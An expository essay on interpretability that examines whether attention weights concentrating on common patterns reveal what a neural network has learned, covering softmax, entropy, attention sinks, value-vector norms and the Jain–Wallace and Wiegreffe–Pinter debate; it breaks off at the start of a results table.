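# Whether attention weights that concentrate on majority patterns show what a model has learned

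## Attention weights, majority patterns and the inference from one to the other

Attention is a component of many neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models. It gives each part of the input a weight between 0 and 1 and combines the parts in proportion to their weights. The weights are easy to extract, and each corresponds to something people recognise, such as a word or a patch of an image. Researchers therefore often draw them as a heat map, with stronger colours for larger weights, and read the map as a record of what the network has learned to use.

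In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography. One classifier, a recurrent network with attention, predicted "software engineer" from an excerpt of the Wikipedia article on Bill Gates. A heat map of its attention weights shows very large weights on the words "software" and "architect". De-Arteaga and colleagues took such weights to indicate which words are most predictive. A reader could naturally infer that the classifier has learned to recognise software engineers by words of this kind.

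Readings like this remain common. *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (2026) plots source words against target words, using weights from the last decoder layer of its translation models. The pattern was nearly diagonal for a clean corpus and blurred for noisier ones. The paper treats the weights as showing the role of each source word in producing each target word.

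Both readings are inferences from the attention weights in a single prediction to what the network learned in training. This inference is hardest to assess when the weights concentrate on a pattern that is common in the training data, because common patterns can receive high weights for more than one reason.

### From scores to weights to output

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, and most later models keep its basic form of attention. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network represents the token at each position by a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head, the unit that does the work, multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every position. The head then takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position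 $j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. This gives the attention score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights multiply the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The output $o_i$ is the sum over all positions $j$ of the attention weight $a_{ij}$ times the value vector $v_j$. A heat map shows the weights but not the value vectors.

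Suppose a query's scores against four keys are 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives about 7, 1, 1 and 1, and divides by the total of 10. The weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 5 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged. The weights for one query always sum to 1, so each is a share of a fixed total. A position can gain weight because the scores elsewhere fell, and some position has to receive weight even when no key fits the query well.

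Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ also affects how concentrated the weights are. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the components of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Their heads used 64 components, so undivided scores would typically differ by 8 or more, and a gap of 8 makes one weight about 3,000 times as large as another. Such a head would look extremely selective before it had learned anything. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the scores down because they were concerned that softmax passes on almost no training signal when the scores differ this much.

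Each layer of a transformer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and passes them through one more learned matrix. The encoder in Vaswani and colleagues' standard translation model had six layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 heat maps for a single sentence. Vaswani and colleagues printed some of these maps in an appendix and suggested that the design might also make models more interpretable. In one map, two heads in the fifth layer place very sharp weights from the word "its", apparently resolving what the pronoun refers to.

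The network behind the Gates example is simpler. It has one set of attention weights per biography and uses a single learned vector as the query for every text. The value at each word is the hidden state of a recurrent network that runs over the biography in both directions. The same weighted sum then goes directly into the layer that predicts the occupation.

### How concentrated is concentrated?

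The usual measure of concentration is Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j,$$

which is 0 when one position holds all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ positions share it evenly. For the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the large weight adds 0.25 and each small one 0.23, for a total of 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Four even weights give 1.39 nats.

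Entropy is easier to picture as a count. The effective number of positions, $e^H$, is about 2.6 for the uneven weights and exactly 4 for the even ones. Ecologists use the same conversion for species. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes the result as the number of types in an imagined collection that is perfectly balanced and just as diverse as the real one. This count is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how heavily they discount rare types, as *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains. For the uneven weights, the Hill number that counts all types equally is 4. Another, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, discounts rare types more strongly than entropy does and gives 1.9. Since the number of positions a head attends to depends on the measure, a paper that reports such a number should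 say which measure it used.

Context length also matters. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) measures an effective count called the participation ratio for contexts of 16 to 128 tokens. The count grew roughly in proportion to the length, which the paper attributes to softmax and not to anything the model had learned. Many researchers therefore divide entropy by $\ln n$, so that 0 means all the weight is on one position and 1 means it is spread evenly. Our uneven weights score 0.68 on this scale. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) applies the scale to image patches, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies it to a model for tables, where the positions are blocks of columns. The two tables in that study had 4 and 35 blocks, so the largest possible raw entropy was about 2.6 times as high for the second table as for the first.

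Averaging attention weights before computing entropy can also give a different result from computing entropy first. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first position in one example and all of it on the second in another. The entropy is 0 in each example, but the averaged weights are split evenly and have entropy 0.69. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* warns against averaging first because it can never lower the entropy and usually raises it. Some studies average first on purpose. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, bases its main score on weights averaged over all heads in a layer. A high score may mean that every head spreads its weight widely, or that each head focuses sharply on a different position.

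A single position can also dominate the figure. Language models often give a large share of weight to the first token regardless of what that token is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the average attention entropy of LLaMA-8B, a language model from Meta, is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. If those figures are in nats, excluding the first token raises the effective number of positions from about 3 to about 14.

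Bright cells on an attention map are an even rougher guide. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) distinguishes the number of large weights from the number of positions needed to hold most of the total weight. If scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the number of large weights, for a suitable threshold, grows only with the logarithm of the row's length, yet it takes about 61% of the positions to hold 90% of the weight. A row of 10,000 positions would then have roughly nine bright cells, but it would take some 6,100 positions to hold 90% of the weight.

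None of these measures accounts for the value vectors. *Relevant and Irrelevant* notes that two sets of weights can have the same entropy even if one falls on informative positions and the other on noise.

### Three things people call a majority pattern

A frequent token is one that appears often in the text as a whole, such as "the" or a comma. Such tokens do receive attention. In a 2020 study by Mohankumar and colleagues, punctuation drew a significant amount of attention on several datasets, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) recount in their literature survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*

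A feature present in most examples is a different case, because we count examples rather than tokens. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text contains a pronoun". It may occur only once per text and still be present in nearly all texts. If it is present in every text, its presence can't help predict the label. Bibal and colleagues, describing work by Bai and colleagues, note that if someone adds the same random tokens to every document in a collection, a model may still come to treat some of them as important for one class.

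In the remaining sense, a majority pattern is a link between a feature and a label that holds in most of the relevant examples. In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, 14.6% of the surgeons are women, so "surgeon" goes with "man" in about 85% of surgeon biographies. A minority case is an example in which the majority pattern is absent or points to the wrong answer, such as the biography of a female surgeon. A classifier based on word presence alone, with no attention, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones.

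A word can fit one of the three senses without fitting the others. "The" is frequent and appears in almost every biography, but it has no particular tie to any occupation. "Surgery" must be rare in a collection where professors account for 118,400 of 397,340 biographies, yet it is strongly tied to one label. The pronoun "he" fits all three senses because it is a common token, appears in a large share of the biographies, and goes with some occupations far more than others. A heat map that shows a heavy weight on "he" does not by itself show which of these facts produced the weight.

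Summarizing attention over many examples can make the senses even harder to tell apart. To find words that stand in for gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a second network to predict gender from biographies without names and pronouns. They added up the attention each word received across the test set, and the words with the largest totals were consistently "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Such a total rises with the weight a word gets each time and with how often it occurs. Frequency alone cannot have produced this list, because the words are about gender and very common words like "the" and "of" are absent.

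### Evidence is a lower bar than explanation

An observation $O$ is evidence for a claim $C$ if $O$ is more likely when $C$ is true than when $C$ is false, that is, if $P(O \mid C) > P(O \mid \text{not } C)$. The ratio of these two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. The odds of $C$ after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a large attention weight on "women" is offered as evidence that a classifier uses gender to predict occupation. If, to use invented numbers, such a weight appears in 60% of classifiers that use gender and 40% of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should then put the claim at 60%, so the weight is weak evidence for it. If the weight appears in 60% of both kinds of classifier, the ratio is 1 and the weight is not evidence for or against the claim. A heat map never shows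 how often the weight appears in classifiers that do not use gender, so researchers have to find that out some other way, for instance from untrained models.

Sometimes the ratio is plainly high. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer with eight heads trained to reproduce a fixed linear map. During one short stretch of training, the loss on a single row of the map fell to zero, and the entropy of two heads dropped as they settled on the input positions that row requires. The researchers also raised the scores for the correct positions by hand. In one setting, a model that had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps without this help converged in under 1,000 with it. They could do this because they had built the task and knew the correct positions in advance, which nobody knows for a biography.

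Evidence can also come from outside the attention weights. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender indicators, such as "she" and "he". The attention network changed its prediction for 4.6% of the biographies. This result is direct evidence on whether the network uses gender, and it doesn't depend on interpreting an attention map.

An explanation has to account for why the model produced its output, not just make a claim more likely. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on judging explanations by two separate standards. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model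 is right or the interpretation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg used a fictional system to show how far the standards can diverge. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these heat maps, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the system is built so that the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness. The Gates map is highly plausible, since a person might well have underlined "software" and "architect", but by their argument this is no reason to think the map is faithful.

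They also treated a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. And they wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree, because every interpretation simplifies the model and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. This matters for attention because researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights are an explanation at all. An observation can be useful evidence even if it is far from a complete account, and other accounts of the same prediction may also hold.

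### The inference in six premises

The full inference starts from the observation that a model's attention weights concentrate on a pattern common in its training data, and ends with the conclusion that the model has learned this pattern and uses it to do its task. Six premises connect the observation to the conclusion.

1. A large weight marks a large contribution to the output. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a book-length mathematical treatment, states this outright: the weights determine how much each position contributes. Applied to the Gates map, it means that "architect" did more to produce the answer than any word with a paler colour.

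2. The task needs this pattern, and others would not do as well. If the classifier could have spread its weights over quite different words and still answered "software engineer", the map would show one workable arrangement among several. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how transformers fail, trace this demand for exclusivity to the critics of 2019.

3. The attended position identifies the features that interact. Two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. "Architect" on its own suggests an architect, which is another of the 28 occupations, while "software" and "architect" together suggest a software engineer. A reader who infers this combination from the map assumes that the coloured words are the features the network combined.

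4. Attention gathered there because the pattern is useful, not merely because it is frequent. Training adjusts the weights over a great many examples, and whatever is common takes part in more of those adjustments. The premise is that usefulness for the task, and not the sheer number of encounters, accounts for where the weights ended up.

5. What the model does on common inputs it also does on rare ones. Most heat maps that people look at come from typical examples. Someone who studies the maps of typical surgeon biographies and then speaks of how the classifier recognises surgeons has included the female surgeons in the statement, though few or none of the maps were theirs.

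6. The training objective left the weights free to reflect use. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, including any penalties and any extra emphasis on particular examples. Some objectives act on the weights directly. Mondal and Jagtap describe an image classifier with a second component that has to imitate the first, and one term of the objective rewards similar attention in the two. The weights in that model answer partly to this term. Mondal and Jagtap also cite work by Voita and colleagues in support of a broader point, that the choice of objective shapes a transformer's internal structure even when no term mentions attention.

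Weaker conclusions need fewer of these premises. The claim that the word "architect" influenced the prediction for Gates relies chiefly on the premise about contribution. The claim that the classifier would have been wrong without such words also assumes that no other pattern would have led it to the correct prediction. Concluding what the classifier learned from its 258,370 training biographies, and therefore how it will treat the next software engineer, requires all six premises, including when that engineer's biography contains neither "software" nor "architect".

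## Whether a large weight means a large contribution

The first of the six premises is that a position with a large attention weight contributes a lot to the output. Position $j$ contributes its value vector multiplied by its weight, so the size of its contribution to a single head is

$$\lVert a_{ij} v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert v_j \rVert$ is the length (or norm) of the value vector. A heat map shows only the first factor.

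### Weight times value

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to three positions whose value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 6. Their contributions then have lengths 0.08, 0.30 and 0.30. The first position would dominate the heat map, yet its contribution is about a quarter the size of each of the other two.

The directions of the vectors matter too. If the second and third contributions point the same way, they add up to 0.60, far more than the 0.08 from the first position. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the output is just the 0.08. The heat map would be identical in both cases. Yang and Li note more generally that the values at positions with small weights can cancel or reinforce one another.

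A position with an attention weight of 0.05 can supply most of the output, because the attention formula does not limit the length of a value vector. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) compares attention with a weighted average of predictions from rival hypotheses. In that average, by contrast, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 can add at most 0.05 to the predicted probability of any word, because no prediction exceeds 1.

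Chedid also works out what happens when weight moves between positions. Shifting an amount $\delta$ from position 2 to position 1 changes the output by

$$\Delta o = \delta\,(v_1 - v_2).$$

If two positions have equal value vectors, moving attention weight from one to the other does not change the output. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9, although a reader comparing the two heat maps would draw opposite conclusions about which position contributed more.

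This case also shows that "contribution" can mean two things. When the value vectors are equal, each position's share of the output is exactly proportional to its weight, so a larger weight does mean a larger contribution in that sense. But if we delete the heavier position and rescale the remaining weight to 1, the output stays the same, so the head can produce it without that position. Some experiments on attention measure a position's share of the output, and others measure the effect of removing it.

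Value vectors don't have to be exactly equal for this to matter. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of recurrent networks can be very similar across a text, which limits the effect attention weights can have (recounted in Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*). The classifier behind the Gates map uses hidden states of this kind as its values.

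### Value lengths in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both factors in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words in text. They ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through all 144 of its attention heads. Each input began with a special start token and had a separator token after each paragraph. A head's values pass through one more learned matrix before they join the rest of the network, so they measured the length of each vector after that step.

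In an average head, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from about 1 to 12.7. The start token, separators, periods and commas all received large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and close to zero (−0.06) for all other tokens.

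Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words from most to least frequent in BERT's training data. This rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Frequent words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are shorter, which is almost invisible in the attention weights. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the result does not depend on those tokens.

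A heat map of BERT's attention weights will thus tend to overstate how much frequent tokens contribute compared with rare tokens of equal weight. This applies to majority patterns in the sense of common tokens, but we can't infer from it whether the weights also overstate a common link between a feature and a label, such as the link between "surgeon" and "man".

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, and sinks are the clearest case of tokens that receive heavy weight but contribute little content. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same combination of heavy weights and short vectors at the end-of-sentence token in a German-to-English translation model. For LLaMA-8B, the entropies from *Contribution Weights* allow a rough estimate of how much weight the first-token sink receives. If they described a single set of weights in nats, the first token would hold about 75% of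 the weight, because a share of that size would change the entropy from 2.61 without the token to $0.56 + 0.25 \times 2.61 \approx 1.21$ with it.

One proposed cause is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant to it. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads put their weight on the separator in such cases, which amounts to doing nothing. The separator is always available because every input contains one. They also reported that changing the weights on separators did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. The vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for the separator are short, so a head can place most of its weight there and still add very little. Their measurements do not show how training produced this arrangement.

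A sink still affects the output, because its weight is unavailable to other positions. Suppose a sink holds 75% of the weight. If we remove it and rescale the rest to sum to 1, every other weight becomes four times as large. The sink contributes almost no content, but it keeps the other contributions small. Yang and Li note in their review of methods for saving memory in language models that some keep the sinks along with a window of recent tokens.

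Kobayashi and colleagues suggested designing an attention mechanism that could gather almost no information without relying on a separator. One simple way is to add 1 to the denominator of softmax. Four scores of −5 give four weights of 0.25 under ordinary softmax, but with the extra 1, each weight is about 0.007 and the total is 0.026. The total would then show how much the head was taking in, which ordinary weights cannot show because they always sum to 1. Value vectors could still differ in length, so the weights alone would not give the contributions.

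### Removing the heaviest positions

Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the premise in *Is Attention Interpretable?* using classifiers they had trained to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In each model, they set selected weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classification layer again. They rescaled because the output vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

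This test sets a low bar. It asks only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever happened between the original words and those vectors. (Jain and Wallace set a higher bar in the same year, comparing attention with the importance of the words themselves, and found it an inconsistent guide.)

Some of the models attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, of which there are typically ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the largest weight to removing a random one. In the vast majority of texts, removing the top sentence changed the output more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. But the size of the weight was a poor guide to the size of the effect, since the two removals often changed the output by nearly the same amount even when the top weight was larger by 0.4.

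Removing a sentence rarely changed the predicted class. Across the four datasets, removing the top sentence changed it when removing the random sentence did not in about 8% to 12% of texts, and the reverse happened in roughly 1% to 3%. Neither removal changed the prediction in 84% to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith think one reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

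To deal with redundancy, they removed items one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the prediction changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. Attention often did better than the random order but usually worse than gradients. In each of the 16 models that process words in context before attention, there were at least 1.6 times as many texts where gradients needed fewer removals as texts where attention did. Some models kept their original prediction until most of the items were gone.

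Serrano and Smith nevertheless conceded that the top-weighted item often has more impact than one with a lower weight. They described attention as a noisy predictor of importance, so it still provides some evidence, though weak. Their experiments covered only text classification and did not include transformers. In a transformer with a sink, their rescaling step could have a large effect of its own, because removing the sink would enlarge every other contribution.

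### Weights have no sign

Softmax produces only positive numbers, but a position can count against a prediction. In a classifier of the form behind the Gates map, the score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j a_j\,(w_c \cdot v_j),$$

where $w_c$ contains the final layer's learned numbers for that class and $b_c$ is a constant. The dot product $w_c \cdot v_j$ is positive when a value vector supports the class and negative when it counts against it. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a dot product of −1 lowers the score by 0.6. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a dot product of 4 raises it by 0.8. On the heat map, the first word would look three times as important as the second, and nothing would indicate that it counted against the class.

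Liu and colleagues developed the faithfulness violation test for this problem. They removed the item that an explanation ranked as most important and checked how the model's confidence in its original prediction changed. If the explanation marked the item as supporting the prediction, confidence should have fallen, so they counted a rise as a violation. Because the result can depend on the removal method, they averaged over three: deleting the item, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

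The table gives the share of violations for restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AGNews) and questions about images (VQA 2.0). It compares raw attention weights with weights multiplied by their gradients, by only the sign of the gradient, or by only its absolute size.

| Explanation | Yelp | AGNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
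| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

A violation rate of 40% is not much better than chance, because guessing the direction at random would produce violations half the time. In one Yelp review, the phrases "good service" and "horrible garbage" pushed the prediction in opposite directions, but raw attention gave both a positive weight.

Liu and colleagues concluded that an explanation needs to identify direction. Their results suggest that raw attention fails partly because it has no sign and partly because the item with the largest weight is often the wrong one to rank first. The absolute size of a gradient contains no information about direction, yet including it cut violations by more than a third on every dataset, and on AGNews it helped more than the sign did.

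The measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed was among the worst performers on this test. It multiplies each weight by the length of its vector, which still gives only positive numbers. In two models that answer questions about images, both this measure and raw attention had violation rates of about 40%. Yet in the same models, both did well on some standard tests that remove many items at once. Weights can thus help locate a group of influential items even if they don't show which way the top item pushes the prediction.

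### From one head to the whole network

An attention weight describes one step in a long computation, and a vector in a later layer may already contain information from many other words. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) therefore argued that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. These methods typically trace the whole path from input to output. Many need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so convenience is not a strong reason to prefer attention.

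The most direct measure of a word's effect is the leave-one-out score, the change in the model's output when the word is missing. It requires a separate run for every word, so researchers look for approximations that need less computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these on versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews. The paper mainly examines layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers until each input word has a share.

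This method needs a rule for dividing credit at an attention layer. One version gives half to the attention weights and half to the values, then passes the first half back through softmax to the queries and keys. Another holds the weights fixed and sends all of it through the values. On short texts from the SST dataset, the average correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for the first version and 0.52 for the second. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers and ignores the values, reached only 0.08.

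The better version still uses the attention weights, because they determine how much credit each value receives. The result therefore supports tracking weight and value together, as the formula for a single head suggests. You et al. attribute part of the first version's error to softmax. When all scores are equal, softmax still produces positive weights, and the method distributes credit for this default behaviour as if it reflected something in the input.

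The advantage nearly disappeared on the longer IMDB reviews, where the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. suggest that longer texts may contain more features that vary together. Attention rollout scored 0.04 on IMDB. Integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova discuss, did no better, scoring −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. Giving up attention weights therefore does not guarantee a faithful measure. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, since an input with a masked word may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

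### Where weight and contribution agree

A larger weight most reliably means a larger contribution within a single head whose value vectors have similar lengths. In an average BERT head, a vector whose length is one standard deviation above the mean is about 1.6 times as long as one whose length is one standard deviation below it. If two ordinary words differ in weight by a factor of three, the one with the larger weight will usually contribute more to that head. The same inference could easily be wrong when comparing a word with a separator.

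Very strong concentration can also guarantee that the other positions have little effect on the head's output. Yang and Li show that if some positions hold a share $p$ of the weight, dropping the others and rescaling the remaining weights changes the output by at most $2(1-p)$ times the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the weight on one position, the change is at most a tenth of that length. This bound is informative if the heavy position's own value vector is long. In the example with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the bound on keeping only the first position is 2.4, which is 24 times the length of that position's value vector and therefore too loose to be useful.

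Serrano and Smith found much better agreement between weight and importance in models that apply attention directly to word vectors, without first mixing in context. In these models, the weights ranked importance about as well as gradients or better, and the prediction changed after far fewer removals. Each value represents a single word, so a weight on a position is a weight on that word. These models were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than models that used a recurrent network.

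Translation is another favourable case. Bastings and Filippova point out that translation models perform substantially worse with uniform attention weights, whereas random weights have little effect on text classifiers. Kobayashi and colleagues used their translation model to match each English word with the German word that received the most weight. Compared with a human reference, the matches had an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Using weight times vector length lowered the rate to 25.0%. An established word-alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%.

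These figures depend on which English word the weights are matched to. At the step where the model has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", early layers focus on the German word for "a" and later layers on the German word for "student". Matching the weights to the word being produced raised the best error rate from 29.8% to 47.7%, a much bigger change than including vector length made. Even where weights follow contributions fairly well, a reader who misjudges what the head is doing at that step can draw the wrong conclusion.

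The Gates map has few of these advantages. Its classifier has only one attention layer, so anyone with access to the model could calculate exactly how much each position adds to the score for "software engineer". But the large weight on "architect" applies to a recurrent hidden state, which may also contain information about "software" and the rest of the text.

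## Whether a different attention pattern would serve the model as well

Suppose a classifier combines three words into one score for "positive review". The score is 4 if all the attention weight is on the first word, 2 if it is all on the second, and 0 if it is all on the third. If the weight is split evenly between the first and third words, the score is 2, the same as with all the weight on the second word. The prediction is the same even though the two attention patterns have no word in common.

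The example conflicts with the second premise, which holds that no other pattern would serve the task as well as the one on the map. The longer the text, the more freedom there is to change the weights. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights, and a two-way prediction stays the same as long as they sum to 1 and give the same score. That leaves 177 independent ways to shift weight between words. For the classifier behind the Gates map, the predicted probabilities depend on 27 differences between the scores of 28 occupations. So for any biography longer than 28 words, other weights would leave all 28 probabilities exactly as they were.

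Researchers have mostly argued about how much the weights can change and whether a trained model would ever produce the alternatives, neither of which this count shows.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main models were recurrent networks with one attention layer, like the classifier behind the Gates map. For comparison, they trained simpler models that attend to each word's own vector, which contains no information from the surrounding words.

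The models classified film reviews by sentiment (the SST and IMDB datasets), identified tweets about adverse drug reactions, and separated hockey posts from baseball posts and world news from business news. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia. Other models answered questions about news articles and short artificial stories, or determined whether one sentence follows from another.

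Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the recurrent models, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 for one class of the hockey and baseball posts to 0.47 for one class of the diabetes task. On IMDB it was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds of pairs. Correlations with leave-one-out scores were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, except on the sentence-pair task.

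In the simpler models, the correlation with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. Serrano and Smith found the same contrast in their removal tests. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was weaker in recurrent networks because their hidden states mix information from many words.

Next they randomly shuffled the weights 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative IMDB review, the model put heavy weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed this by a median of only 0.006. The output also changed little in many other cases, including some where a single word had held a very large weight.

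If the probability of "positive" starts at 0.01, a rise of 0.006 would increase the odds by about 60%. The model would still predict a negative review with near certainty, so the arrangement of weights made little practical difference. But changes in probability tend to understate the effect of attention when a model is very confident.

In the last experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights that would give nearly the same output. For a two-way classifier, the problem is

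$$\max_{a'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(a') - \hat{y}(a)| \le 0.01,$$

where $a$ stands for the original weights, $a'$ for the alternative ones and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they have no position in common, as in the three-word example. The search came close to the maximum for a large number of texts. For the negative review, it found weights that emphasised "was" in place of "waste" and still gave 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that both words can't be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights one of them is misleading.

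Sharply concentrated weights were only slightly harder to replace. In every dataset, the search found a quite different pattern for some texts with a very large top weight.

The diabetes task was the main exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different alternative. When it predicted no diabetes, alternatives were easy to find. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a summary are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes, while no particular words indicate its absence.

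### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but criticized the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had set by hand after training, separately for each text. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. No one had shown that any model would produce the alternatives. After Wiegreffe and Pinter first made this argument in a blog post, Jain and Wallace revised their paper and acknowledged that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer.

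Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to requiring that an explanation be unique. They wrote that attention offers one explanation among several, so finding a second does not make the first false or meaningless. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation, though they accept that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one. Wiegreffe and Pinter see no reason to demand uniqueness if an explanation only has to be plausible to people. They agree that the demand makes sense if the explanation has to show how the inputs led to the output, because when a model can give the same prediction with very different attention weights, we can't understand it by looking at those weights.

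Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on recurrent classifiers like Jain and Wallace's. In the simplest, they trained models with the attention weights fixed at equal values. This barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, on the two news-style tasks. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 for world and business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey and baseball. They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention provides little evidence about whether attention explains predictions. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's case, since their lowest correlations came from the hockey and baseball posts.

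For the second test, they retrained the classifiers from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, the weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients look less remarkable.

The third test answered their own main objection. They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights, using the loss

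$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a' \,\Vert\, a).$$

The first term measures how far the two models' predictions differ, the second measures how far their weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours a difference in weights. These weights have to come from one attention layer that works for all texts, unlike those in Jain and Wallace's search.

For the fourth test, they built a simpler model that processes each word without context, and gave it fixed attention weights taken from elsewhere. Weights that mark informative words should help even this model. The table shows F1 scores for the recurrent models and the simpler model. All the trained alternatives use $\lambda = 0.001$.

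| Dataset | Recurrent: learned weights | Recurrent: equal weights | Recurrent: trained alternative | Simpler: learned weights | Simpler: equal weights | Simpler: trained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
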